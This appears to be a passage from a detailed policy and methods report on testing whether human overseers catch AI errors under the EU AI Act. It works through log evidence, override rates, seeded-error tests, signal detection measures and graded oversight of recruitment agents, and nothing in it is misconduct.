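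AESIA refers companies to a self-assessment questionnaire on the key obligations in each article. Its guide to human oversight also lists 32 documents that can help show compliance. The provider writes 20 of them, the deployer writes 11, and they share one. However, 24 of the 32 are about how the system supports other requirements, such as data quality or cybersecurity, or how deployers can monitor those requirements on screen.

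None of the 32 documents specifically records how well overseers did. The list includes a manual for the "forced error" training mode but has no separate entry for the results of that training. A company could therefore have every document on the list without anyone knowing whether its recruiters had caught one in ten planted errors or nine in ten.

The same gap appears in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., December 2025), which maps the Act's requirements to ways of verifying them. The paper, by researchers at public institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, distinguishes two kinds of verification. *Controls* are process-based safeguards such as documentation and governance, while *tests* are empirical evaluations of how a system behaves under specified conditions.

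The mapping has seven verification methods for human agency and oversight, and the researchers classify all of them as controls:

| Method | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|
| Manual override | A human operator can take control at any time |
| Supervisory control | Operators can supervise the system and intervene |
| Strategic governance | The organisation has defined and documented its oversight |
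| Informed consent | Users receive clear information and can refuse consent |
| User preferences | Users can adapt the system's behaviour |
| Opt-in and opt-out | Users can switch AI functions on or off |
| Audit trails | Tamper-evident logs record actions and decisions |

By contrast, five of the seven methods for technical robustness and safety are tests, including stress tests and simulated attacks. An assessor who followed the mapping would learn how the ranker performs under strain, but not how the recruiter performs. None of the seven oversight methods mentions automation bias, although Article 14 names it. Three of them concern users' consent and preferences, which are loosely related to a recruiter's ability to catch errors.

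Buscemi and colleagues do not present their mapping as exhaustive, and they describe controls and tests as complementary. They organised the mapping around the EU's earlier ethics guidelines, which is why it covers consent. An assessor can easily turn some of the controls into tests. To check manual override, for example, the assessor could ask ten recruiters to reverse a rejection and count how many succeed within two minutes. This would test only whether recruiters can use the button when told to. To test whether they notice that an override is needed, the assessor would have to show them wrong outputs.

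### Logs, monitoring and incidents

Once the ranker is in use, the assessor can compare the documents with what happened. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, requires something different. Six months may be too short for recruitment. An employer that hires trainees every autumn and deletes its logs each spring cannot compare one year's rejections with the next. It may also have no logs left to produce when an applicant's discrimination claim reaches court.

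#### What a log can prove

A log can meet the duty to keep records without showing that oversight was possible. Janssen makes this argument about AI agents in the technical report *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (July 2026), but it also applies to simpler systems. A basic log records that something happened, when it happened, and whether the system allowed it. To establish that a human could have intervened, the assessor also needs to know whether somebody had the authority to do so at that moment and enough time to act.

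Suppose two employers' logs contain the same line: "Application 212, score 41, rejection confirmed by user 7 at 14:03." The first employer's software sends rejections at midnight, so the recruiter had almost ten hours to change their mind. The second employer's software had already emailed the rejection at 13:58, as soon as it calculated the score, and clicking "confirm" only closed the file. Nobody there could have stopped the rejection, but an assessor couldn't tell that from the log line.

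Recording when the rejection left the system and what user 7 was allowed to do at that time would fix this. Logging when the recruiter opened the application would also help, as evidence of attention. Recording more events of the same kind would not help. Janssen predicts that bigger logs will add less and less to oversight unless they also contain these missing connections.

The argument is persuasive for a case like this one, since nobody can draw different conclusions from identical records. But the information need not all be in one log. An assessor can combine software settings that show when emails go out with a dated list of each user's permissions. Janssen also accepts that the information is necessary but not sufficient. A record may be false, or it may accurately show ten hours in which the recruiter could have acted and did nothing. The report proposes an experiment in which three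 panels of experts would try to answer such questions from basic or richer records, but it has no results yet.

#### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, under a plan that is part of the technical documentation. For oversight, the assessor should look for corrections that led to a change. An adequate entry might be: "In March, recruiters at six customers corrected scores for Portuguese diplomas. We fixed the fault in version 3.2 and told all customers to recheck affected applications." The entry "No problems reported" means little unless the provider can show that recruiters had an easy way to report problems.

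The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, generally within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is shorter for deaths and some other very serious cases. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, even if nobody is physically injured. If the ranker's treatment of career breaks unlawfully discriminates against women, who take more parental leave, that could well be a reportable incident.

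Companies may find such cases hard to recognise, because discrimination usually becomes visible only across many decisions. The Commission prepared draft guidance and a reporting template, and its consultation on them closed on 7 November 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). An assessor can ask the employer who decides when a pattern of corrections has become an incident. If nobody does, the recruiter may keep correcting the same error for a year without anyone reporting it to the authority.

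### Why the override rate is not enough

The override rate, the share of outputs that people change, is the easiest figure for companies to take from their logs, but it reveals very little about the quality of oversight. Suppose two teams of recruiters each handle 1,000 recommendations from a ranker to invite or reject an applicant. The ranker gets 50 of each team's recommendations wrong, and each team overrides 40.

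| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 38 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Correct recommendations changed by mistake | 2 | 35 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 14 | 80 |

Team A misses 12 errors and adds 2, which leaves 14 wrong decisions. Team B misses 45 and adds 35, which leaves 80. Following the ranker in every case would have led to 50 wrong decisions, so Team B's oversight is worse than none. Both teams have the same override rate, so an assessor who looked only at that rate would rate them equally.

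Blind re-review of a sample, as in the aid office, can distinguish them. For each team, the employer could take all 40 overrides and a random 240 of the other 960 applications, and mix them so that the reviewers cannot tell which were overrides. At 4 minutes each, reviewing the 280 applications takes just under 19 hours.

On average, the reviewers will find 3 missed errors among Team A's 240 unchanged applications and about 11 among Team B's. Because the sample covers a quarter of the unchanged applications, the employer multiplies these numbers by four to estimate the total:

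*catch rate = errors corrected ÷ (errors corrected + estimated errors missed)*

This gives 38 ÷ (38 + 12) = 76% for Team A and about 5 ÷ (5 + 45) = 10% for Team B. Chance will affect these estimates somewhat. If the reviewers happened to find 5 missed errors in Team A's sample instead of 3, its estimated catch rate would fall to 66%, still far above Team B's.

Assessors need both parts of the sample. Reviewing only the overrides would show that 35 of Team B's 40 changes were mistakes. But a third team that corrected five obvious errors and approved everything else would appear perfect, because the 45 errors it missed would all be among the approvals.

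The calculation assumes that the reviewers know the right answer, but recruitment decisions often have no agreed right answer. The employer can have two people judge each application separately against the criteria in the job advertisement, and count a recommendation as wrong only if both reject it. This takes twice as long and leaves some cases undecided. If the reviewers disagree about most of the sample, the criteria are too vague for anyone to use in overseeing the ranker.

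## Testing whether overseers catch errors

An assessor can check whether clerks in the aid office catch the system's errors by working through a checklist, or by giving the clerks some wrong proposals and counting how many they spot. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2026) describes this choice as a central difficulty in checking compliance with Article 14. Checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while empirical tests take a lot of resources and depend on the context.

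The workshop paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives examples of both checklists and empirical tests. A checklist might ask whether anyone has told the overseer that people tend to trust AI too much, or whether the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor a system for a set time while researchers measured whether they detected wrong outputs and overrode them correctly. Empirical testing requires people who can design and interpret such studies, and one study is often not enough.

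Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with empirical testing, for example by adding a test when the checklist result is not clear enough. But a clear result can still be wrong, since an office can meet every item on the checklist while its clerks miss most errors. It makes more sense to use the checklist first to rule out arrangements that cannot work, such as 2.1 minutes per file, and then test the ones that pass.

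### Whether Article 9 requires a test of people

The legal basis for testing is Article 9 on risk management, whose current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. Under paragraph 6, testing must ensure that high-risk systems comply with "the requirements set out in this Section". Paragraph 8 requires providers to test systems before selling them, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". For oversight, the metric could be the share of wrong proposals that clerks catch, with a threshold of, say, 75%.

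Article 9 does not expressly mention testing overseers, and there are arguments against reading it to require such tests. It requires tests of the AI *system*, which the Act defines as machine-based. Paragraph 3 also limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. The provider of the aid system does not control how many clerks an office employs or how good they are.

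The arguments for including people are stronger. "This Section" contains Article 14, which mainly requires that people can effectively oversee the system, and testing the software alone cannot show that. Testing under paragraph 6 is also meant to identify the most appropriate risk management measures, and these include oversight measures. Paragraph 5 requires providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer, and the likely context of use.

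The Act is best read as requiring a provider to test whether people like the expected overseers can catch errors using its screens and instructions, but not to test every deployer's staff. No court has confirmed this reading. The Act does not expressly require deployers to run such tests, but Article 26(2) requires them to assign competent overseers, and a test is the most direct evidence of competence.

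### Designing the test

The aid system is easier to test than the CV ranker because benefits law usually determines how much a family should receive, so the tester knows which proposals are wrong.

#### People and working conditions

The participants should resemble the people who will do the job. For the aid system, they should be ordinary benefits clerks from several offices, with the training specified in the instructions for use. The provider's engineers know too much about the software, and an office that picks its two best clerks will get a result that its other clerks cannot match.

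Participants should also have the same information as real overseers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed data from earlier research that had reached optimistic conclusions about people's ability to check AI models. They found that the evaluators had information the models lacked, which probably contributed to the good results. A test of the aid system would be similarly misleading if participants saw each family's complete file but clerks saw only a summary.

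If clerks have 6 minutes per file at work, participants should have 6 minutes too. At that pace, 200 files take 20 hours, or about three working days. A test this long is expensive, but it reproduces some of the tedium that a one-hour session would leave out.

A provider should also give test participants the same instructions that its customers' overseers will get, or it may end up testing a procedure that nobody will use. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports on a workshop study in which participants were asked to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most started by trying to grade all the tests themselves and compare their grades with the AI's. This is a different job from overseeing the AI, and real overseers rarely have time for it. Some groups then proposed concentrating on critical cases, such as students who failed because the AI had given them too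 few points.

#### Seeded errors

The seeded errors (wrong outputs planted in the test) should be of the kinds listed in the risk file. For the aid system, these might be a misread rent, an overlooked disability supplement and a former partner the software still counts as part of the household. Some errors should make the aid amount too low and others too high.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, recommends that the tester first establish the right answer independently, keep a verified reference, and then introduce one known change. For example, the tester takes a correct proposal of 310 euros and removes the disability supplement, which lowers the amount to 180 euros. Because the file contains only one fault, the tester can ask the clerk to point to it. A clerk who rejects the proposal for a fault that isn't there has not caught the error.

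Testing overseers with errors that are easy to see will make oversight look better than it is. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an AI agent. The agent's code sometimes failed visibly and sometimes contained a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they felt highly confident. A test of the aid system should therefore contain few obvious errors, such as blank fields or negative amounts. Asking clerks how sure they feel can't replace deliberately inserting errors to see whether they catch them.

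Some seeded errors will turn out to be unfair tests. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) planted 34 wrong scores in an AI's assessments of teaching videos but counted only 26, excluding those where expert consensus was unclear or where spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. Before the test, a provider should have specialists check each seeded error and should write down its rules for exclusion. Otherwise it could improve its result afterwards by excluding errors that clerks missed.

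#### Pass marks

Article 9 requires the pass marks to be "prior defined", so the provider has to set them before it sees any results. Langer and colleagues warn that a company that sets them afterwards could justify any oversight arrangement as the "best possible" one.

A test needs at least two pass marks, one for the share of wrong outputs that overseers catch and one for the share of correct outputs that they change by mistake.

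The most serious kind of error may need its own pass mark. Suppose the test contains 60 misread rents and 30 missing disability supplements. Clerks who catch 54 of the misread rents and none of the missing supplements catch 60% of all the errors, but they don't protect disabled people from losing the supplement.

#### The person, the system and both together

The tester should compare three results: how often clerks are right without the system, how often the system is right without clerks, and how often the final decision is right when clerks review the system's proposals. The second result needs no extra test, since the tester already knows which proposals are wrong. So that no clerk sees the same file twice, half the clerks can do the first set of files unaided and the second set with the system, while the other half do the first set with the system and the second unaided.

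Recchia and colleagues argue that it is important to test whether oversight does better than deferring to the model. If it does not, overseers add delay and cost without making decisions more accurate, although they may still prevent the most harmful errors.

A stricter test is whether the clerks and the system together do better than either alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this "synergy" and treats it as the most demanding form of effective oversight. In the less demanding forms, people detect the system's errors or take over when it fails or reaches its limits. Article 14 does not require synergy, because it aims to reduce risks. But if clerks make better decisions without the system, the office needs another reason for using it, such as speed.

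#### Measuring automation bias

A tester needs results from unaided clerks to tell whether an error got through because of automation bias or because the clerk did not know the rule. Suppose clerks who review the system's proposals accept 40% of the seeded errors, while clerks who work out the same files unaided make the same mistakes 15% of the time. The difference of 25 percentage points estimates how much the wrong proposals misled the reviewing clerks. Training in benefits law might reduce the 15% error rate, but reducing the 25-point difference requires a different remedy, such as asking clerks to enter their own amount before they see the system's proposal.

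The draft standard prEN 18229-3 has separate headings for "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias". In DIN's table of contents, both sections and the clause after them start on page 21, so the testing section is probably too short to contain a full protocol. The heading does not show whether the test is compulsory, but having a separate section on testing suggests that the drafters did not consider a warning notice enough.

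### Reading the result with signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing error detection with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. The theory separates *sensitivity* (how well overseers can tell wrong outputs from correct ones) from *response bias* (how readily they report an error on the evidence they have).

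Suppose a clerk reviews 200 proposals, of which 20 are wrong. The clerk rejects 12 of the wrong proposals and 9 of the 180 correct ones. The *hit rate*, the theory's name for the catch rate, is 12 ÷ 20 = 60%. The *false alarm rate*, the share of correct proposals that the clerk rejects, is 9 ÷ 180 = 5%.

The theory assumes that each proposal gives the clerk a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. The strength of these impressions follows a bell curve for correct proposals, and a bell curve of the same width but with a higher average for wrong ones. The curves overlap because some errors look harmless and some correct amounts look odd. The clerk rejects every proposal whose impression is stronger than a cut-off.

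The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(60%) is 0.253 and *z*(5%) is −1.645. Sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) = 0.253 + 1.645 ≈ 1.90*

If *d′* were 0, the clerk would be guessing. The *criterion*, written *c*, measures response bias. It shows how far the clerk's cut-off lies from the midpoint between the peaks:

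*c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.253 − 1.645) ≈ 0.70*

A positive criterion means that the clerk is reluctant to reject proposals. This clerk misses 40% of wrong proposals but rejects only 5% of correct ones. At a criterion of 0, the two percentages would be equal.

#### Better information or greater caution

The office can try to raise the hit rate in two ways. It could give the clerk better information, such as a screen showing the family's income and supplements next to the proposal. Or it could tell the clerk to be more cautious and reject anything doubtful. The table shows possible results, assuming that the clerk finds the right amount after rejecting a wrong proposal but ends up with a wrong amount after rejecting a correct one.

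| Clerk | Wrong proposals rejected | Correct proposals rejected | *d′* | *c* | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 180 (5%) | 1.90 | 0.70 | 17 |
| With greater caution | 16 of 20 (80%) | 27 of 180 (15%) | 1.88 | 0.10 | 31 |
| With better information | 15 of 20 (75%) | 4 of 180 (2%) | 2.68 | 0.67 | 9 |

Greater caution moves the clerk's cut-off but hardly changes sensitivity. The clerk catches four more errors but rejects 18 more correct proposals, so the number of wrong decisions rises above the 20 that the system would have made alone. A tester who looked only at hit rates would still prefer the cautious clerk. Better information raises sensitivity and barely moves the cut-off.

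The office should still accept many false alarms if a missed error leaves a family unable to pay the rent and a false alarm only leads to a second check that confirms the original amount.

When clerks miss an error, the tester should find out why. Gaube and colleagues distinguish information that is unavailable to the overseer, information the overseer does not notice, and information the overseer misinterprets. After the test, the tester can go through the missed files with the clerk. The provider has to change the screen if the supplement was not on it, and the clerk needs training if they saw the supplement but thought it did not apply.

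#### How many errors to seed

Twenty seeded errors are too few for a precise result. The clerk caught 12 of them, but the true catch rate may be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, according to the 95% Wilson interval, a common method that suits small samples. The estimate of the false alarm rate is more precise, with an interval of roughly 3% to 9%, because the test contained 180 correct proposals.

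About 92 seeded errors would narrow the uncertainty in the hit rate to roughly plus or minus 10 percentage points:

*number of errors ≈ 1.96² × 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 92*

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.10 is the margin of error the tester accepts. If one proposal in ten is wrong, a test with 92 errors needs 920 files. Reviewing them takes 92 hours at 6 minutes each, and working them out unaided takes another 123 hours at 8 minutes each. The total of 215 hours is about six weeks' work for one full-time clerk. A village with only one official cannot spare that time, though a provider that sells its system across Europe can.

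Several clerks can share the work, but their combined result is less certain than the formula implies if their abilities differ greatly or they all find the same files difficult. Dong and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by calculating uncertainty from whole videos instead of treating each score as independent.

The pass mark should account for the uncertainty. A provider that wants to show that clerks catch at least 60% of errors can require the lower end of the interval to reach 60%. The clerks then have to catch 17 of 20 seeded errors (85%) or 65 of 92 (71%), which gives the provider a reason to run a larger test. If only the raw percentage counted, the provider could run a small test and hope to pass by luck.

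### When errors are rarer in life than in the test

Testers usually seed more errors than the system makes, because otherwise the test would take too long. But oversight that works well in the test may do harm in ordinary use. The clerk in the example reduced wrong decisions from 20 to 17 when 10% of the proposals were wrong. In ordinary use, the aid system gets only 5% wrong, or 20 of its 400 proposals a day.

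At the same hit and false alarm rates, clerks would catch 12 of those 20 errors, miss 8, and wrongly change 19 of the 380 correct proposals. That makes 27 wrong decisions, compared with 20 if nobody had checked. The clerks would still do more good than harm if a missed error is at least 1.6 times (19 ÷ 12) as harmful as a wrong change. The provider should recalculate its results for the real error rate before deciding whether the oversight has passed.

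The hit rate is also likely to fall, because people miss things more often when they are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood cells. When 10% of the images showed such cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, because voting reinforces a mistake that most people make. An office therefore cannot assume that three clerks who vote will catch more errors than one.

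The simplest approach is to test overseers at the system's real error rate. If that rate is 5%, a test with 92 errors needs 1,840 files, which take 184 hours to review. For a system that is wrong once in a thousand cases, the same test would need 92,000 files, far too many to be practical.

For such a system, the tester can combine the sensitivity from the test with the false alarm rate in ordinary work. Correct proposals are plentiful there, so the false alarm rate is fairly easy to estimate by having somebody re-review a sample of the clerks' decisions. If clerks wrongly reject 2% of correct proposals in ordinary work, and their sensitivity is the same as in the test, then:

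*z(hit rate) = d′ + z(false alarm rate) = 1.90 − 2.05 ≈ −0.16*

This corresponds to a hit rate of about 44%, compared with 60% in the test. The actual rate may be even lower, because clerks who rarely find an error may also read less carefully, which would lower their sensitivity.

Feedback can partly counteract the prevalence effect. In a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells among the unlabelled images at 20% and mixed in other images for which participants were told the right answer. When half of these feedback images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Practice files with many errors might similarly make clerks more willing to reject, but the office would have to watch for overcorrection.

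### When overseers know that somebody is testing them

Clerks who know that a file may contain a planted error will probably read it more carefully. Dong and colleagues reached a reasonable compromise between honesty and realism by telling their experts that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but not that anybody had planted errors. The planted scores looked just like the others.

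A tester can also measure how much telling overseers to look for errors affects the share they catch. *Known Good, Known Bad* recommends comparing neutral conditions with ones that explicitly call for an audit. If clerks catch 80% of seeded errors when their task is to look for faults but only 50% when their task is to process applications, the 50% is the better estimate of how many they catch in ordinary work.

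Checking the logs takes less work. If clerks spent 6 minutes on each file during the test and a month later spend only 3, the test result no longer describes what they do. Adding invented families to the ordinary queue, as the office might do to keep clerks alert, gives a more realistic result than any separate test. The office should tell its staff that it does this, without revealing when.

### When nobody agrees on the right answer

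The CV ranker is harder to test than the aid system because people disagree about what a fair ranking is. Langer and colleagues point out that no system can satisfy all of the several definitions of fairness at once. A tester therefore has to choose a standard before counting unfair outputs, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker also argue.

The provider can write such a standard into the risk file, for example that a career break must not lower an applicant's score if their qualifications and years of experience are the same. The tester then copies a CV, adds an 18-month break, leaves everything else relevant unchanged, and deliberately gives the copy a score 9 points lower than the original's. This score is wrong by the chosen standard, even if people disagree about who deserves the job. Critics can still reject the standard, but they know what the provider tested.

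Some unfairness becomes visible only across many decisions, so pairs of CVs cannot show whether people recognise it. The provider could instead give reviewers batches of 100 ranked applications, with applicants who have career breaks put at a disadvantage in some batches, and ask which batches are unfair. Each batch yields only one answer, so even 20 unfair and 20 fair batches would require 4,000 applications, and the result would be as imprecise as the clerk's 12 out of 20. Software can calculate differences between groups much faster than reviewers can, which leaves reviewers to judge whether the differences are justified.

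Some cases will remain disputed. Excluding them makes the hit rate easier to interpret, but also removes the cases that need the most judgement. The tester could keep them in a separate part of the test and examine the recruiters' reasons, without marking their decisions right or wrong.

### How far a result transfers, and when to repeat the test

A test result applies to the people, workload, errors and system version tested. A provider can make the result more useful to others by publishing these conditions with it. For example, it might report that benefits clerks with at least two years' experience and 6 minutes per file caught 75% of the errors of three named kinds. An office that gives its clerks 3 minutes per file would then know that the figure does not apply to it.

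The office could also run its own test with 20 seeded errors, which is enough to reveal a large drop in performance but not a modest one. If its clerks catch only 8, the interval runs from 22% to 61%, so they are very probably doing worse than the provider's 75%. If they catch 12, the interval includes 75%, and the office cannot tell whether they are doing worse.

Langer and colleagues list when to update a test as an open question in their 2026 paper. Article 9(2) requires "regular systematic review and updating" of risk management throughout a system's lifetime, but does not set an interval. A sensible office would repeat the test whenever a serious error gets through, and after a new version of the model, a redesigned screen, a change in benefits law, a large rise in workload or the departure of several experienced clerks. It would also replace the seeded errors from time to time, because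 clerks will remember them and tell their colleagues.

A more accurate model is also a reason to repeat the test, because its errors will be rarer and may be harder to spot. Recchia and colleagues warn that the advantage people have from knowing things a model does not will shrink as models become more capable.

### Who could set the pass mark

The Act does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch. By default, the provider decides, because Article 9 requires it to test against thresholds defined in advance and to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This lets the provider set its own exam, but an assessor can ask it to derive the pass mark from the harm it is prepared to accept:

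*required hit rate = 1 − acceptable undetected errors ÷ expected errors*

If the aid system makes 20 errors a day and the provider considers 5 undetected errors acceptable, clerks have to catch 75% of the errors. If they catch only 60%, the provider can improve either the oversight or the system. Without better oversight, the system could make at most 12 errors a day, of which clerks would miss about 5. An assessor can check this arithmetic and can also challenge the claim that undetected errors affecting 5 families a day are acceptable.

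A harmonised standard could limit the provider's freedom by setting a minimum number of seeded errors, requiring results for the person, the system and both together, and explaining how to adjust for rare errors. A single pass mark for every sector would make little sense, since a missed error in an insulin pump can kill someone, while an aid office can often make up an underpayment later. More specific standards or guidance could set figures for particular uses, such as recruitment or public aid. None of the headings in the oversight draft mentions a pass mark.

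Researchers may be able to supply ready-made tests, which could save small offices much of the cost of designing their own. An Austrian project listed in FFG's *Evaluation of human oversight for AI and development of an assessment tool* (2025) was due to run until January 2026. Such a tool could measure how many errors clerks miss, but someone must still judge how many are acceptable, given the harm to families. For public aid, elected representatives are better placed to make that judgement than a software company.

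## Overseeing AI agents and systems too fast to follow

An AI agent is a system that carries out many steps towards a goal with little human input. The CV ranker only gives the recruiter a list. An agent could read the same 600 applications, write to applicants whose papers are incomplete, book interviews in the hiring manager's calendar and reject everyone else. By the time the recruiter looked at the result, the agent's actions would already have affected most applicants.

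The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents fall under the ordinary definition of an AI system, so an agent is high-risk on the same grounds as any other system. The Commission adds that its thinking on agents is "only preliminary". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that the same technology can be high-risk in one use and not in another. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk whatever its provider calls it, while one that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties.

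Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, providers of AI agents, like providers of other systems, cannot avoid the high-risk class by adding a human approval step or splitting the work between linked agents. An office agent advertised for almost any task also counts as high-risk, unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in all its materials.

If an AI agent's provider has excluded recruitment as a use and an employer adapts the agent for it anyway, the employer can become the provider and take on the duties in Article 14. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a gap in the amended Act, which requires the original provider to help, for example by disclosing known limitations, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. Without that help, the employer would have to design oversight for an agent it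 knows little about.

### Where the five abilities become hard to secure

Suppose the recruitment agent takes 1,400 actions for one vacancy. It scores 600 CVs, asks 200 applicants for missing information, books 40 interviews and sends 560 rejections.

Point (a) of Article 14(4) requires the recruiter to be able to monitor the agent, which means following chains of steps instead of single outputs. The agent might fail to recognise a Portuguese diploma, ask the applicant for a certificate, fail to open the file, record that the applicant did not reply, and send a rejection. A recruiter who checks only the last step would think the applicant had ignored a request. If the agent also keeps information from earlier vacancies, its behaviour may change, and what the recruiter learned about it in January may be wrong by June.

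Automation bias, the subject of point (b), is harder to resist when the agent has already acted. A ranked list prompts the overseer to decide about each applicant, whereas "40 interviews booked, 560 applications closed" reports decisions already made. Point (c) requires the overseer to be able to interpret output correctly, which is also hard here because "closed" may cover both people who lacked a qualification and people whose replies the agent could not read.

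Under point (d), the recruiter must be able to override or reverse what the agent does. They can correct a score but cannot unsend an email. To reinstate a rejected applicant after the agent has filled all 40 interview slots, they must find another slot or cancel somebody else's interview.

The stop button in point (e) can leave work half done. Suppose 70 applicants have until Friday to answer a question, after which the employer's software closes their applications. If the recruiter halts the agent on Thursday, the system is in a safe state only if the deadlines stop too and somebody reads the replies.

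### Whether Article 14 assumes too much control

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible, and that this kind of control is hard to establish for agents. Agents can work faster than any person, and several may interact. An automatic kill switch needs a list of triggering events, which is difficult to write for an agent that meets new situations. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to. The agent's provider also often builds on another company's model, and the Act may not require that company to disclose enough for close oversight.

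The argument is most convincing for irreversible actions. For example, if a rejected applicant has already accepted another job, the recruiter can't bring them back by overriding the rejection.

This criticism is weakest when aimed at the wording of Article 14. Article 14(1) is a design requirement, so if nobody can effectively oversee high-risk agents "during the period in which they are in use", the natural conclusion is that those agents do not comply. The provider can often slow an agent down. For example, software that holds every rejection until the next afternoon gives the recruiter hours to act. Gardhouse and colleagues are right that such oversight costs money and removes part of the reason for using an agent, but Article 14 makes no exception for that.

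They also say that the Act does not oblige deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. This seems too strong, because deployers must follow the instructions for use, which must describe those measures. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this general duty extends to complex arrangements. A provider can reduce the doubt by describing each task precisely.

### Grading oversight action by action

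An employer could make the recruiter approve every action, but at 4 minutes for each rejection and 1 minute for each of the other 840 actions, this would take just over 51 hours. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) objects that sending every action to a reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose". Hurried approvals may not satisfy even the letter of Article 14, since they are not effective oversight.

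Nannini and colleagues propose setting the level of oversight separately for each action. Each action starts with a risk level based on its type, and live information about the case can raise it, for example when a score falls close to the cut-off. The resulting level determines whether somebody approves the action beforehand, watches it happen or reviews it later, and who has the authority to decide. Later review is not enough when an irreversible action, such as sending an email, would leave an unacceptable risk. While one action waits for approval, the agent continues with work that does not depend on it. For example, while the recruiter considers a rejection, the agent could book other interviews but not give away the slot that this applicant might need.

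The best argument for varying the level of oversight by action is Article 14(3), which requires oversight to be commensurate with risk, autonomy and context. The same agent performs both trivial and serious actions, so a single level of oversight would be excessive for some and inadequate for others.

This may save less time than it seems to. If the recruiter spends a minute on each of the 40 bookings and 20 unusual questions, and sees the scores only alongside the proposed rejections, overseeing the 840 minor actions takes 1 hour instead of 14. Reviewing the 560 rejections still takes more than 37 hours.

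To save more, the employer could require approval only for the 120 rejections closest to the cut-off, which takes 8 hours. The agent would then reject 440 people whose applications nobody had read, and the employer would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. The grading would also miss the applicants who most need human review. An unrecognised diploma produces a very low score, far from the cut-off, so the software would treat that rejection as safe. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that no existing infrastructure provides the graded oversight they describe.

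Graded oversight fits the words "in use", at least for actions that wait for a person. Nannini and colleagues go further and argue that the provider needs continuous records showing that people actually oversaw the agent's actions. Such records would be excellent evidence, but Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, and whether the employer's staff carry it out is mainly a matter for Article 26.

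### Setting limits before the agent acts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, move part of the human judgement to before the agent acts. The person in charge writes a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content, which for the recruitment agent might look like this:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Find 40 applicants who meet the advertised criteria, and put fairness before speed |
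| Authorisation boundaries | The agent may ask for certificates, but never about health or family plans |
| Considerations | A career break does not count against an applicant |
| Escalation triggers | The agent hands over to the recruiter if it cannot identify a diploma, or if applicants with career breaks drop out twice as often as others |

Training and technical limits must then make the agent follow the agenda. Afterwards, the recruiter inspects the agent's actions for patterns as well as single mistakes, and revises the agenda for the next round.

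This approach deals well with harm that builds up from small, reasonable decisions. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for declining each meeting, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students, because their requests tend to arrive at short notice. A recruitment agent that gives interview slots to whoever replies first could similarly exclude people who can answer only in the evening. A recruiter approving the bookings one by one would probably not notice, but a rule that keeps slots open for 48 hours would largely prevent the problem.

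The main weakness is that an agenda can exist on paper without controlling the agent. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that documented agendas and regular inspections can create an illusion of control. They also think today's agents probably do not meet the technical conditions for their approach, which include that people can check the agent's conduct against the agenda and that revisions take effect reliably. Even with a working agenda, the recruiter may discover an unforeseen problem only after it has harmed somebody.

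Judgement exercised in advance less clearly counts as oversight "during the period in which they are in use". Baum and Laux distinguish the time when a system is processing inputs for its deployer from the longer time between its first deployment and its retirement. Limits set in advance fall only within the longer period. The word "period" fits that one better, so an agenda that the recruiter revises every Friday in light of the week's results can plausibly count as oversight. By Baum and Laux's criterion, a limit that nobody can revisit after launch is only design.

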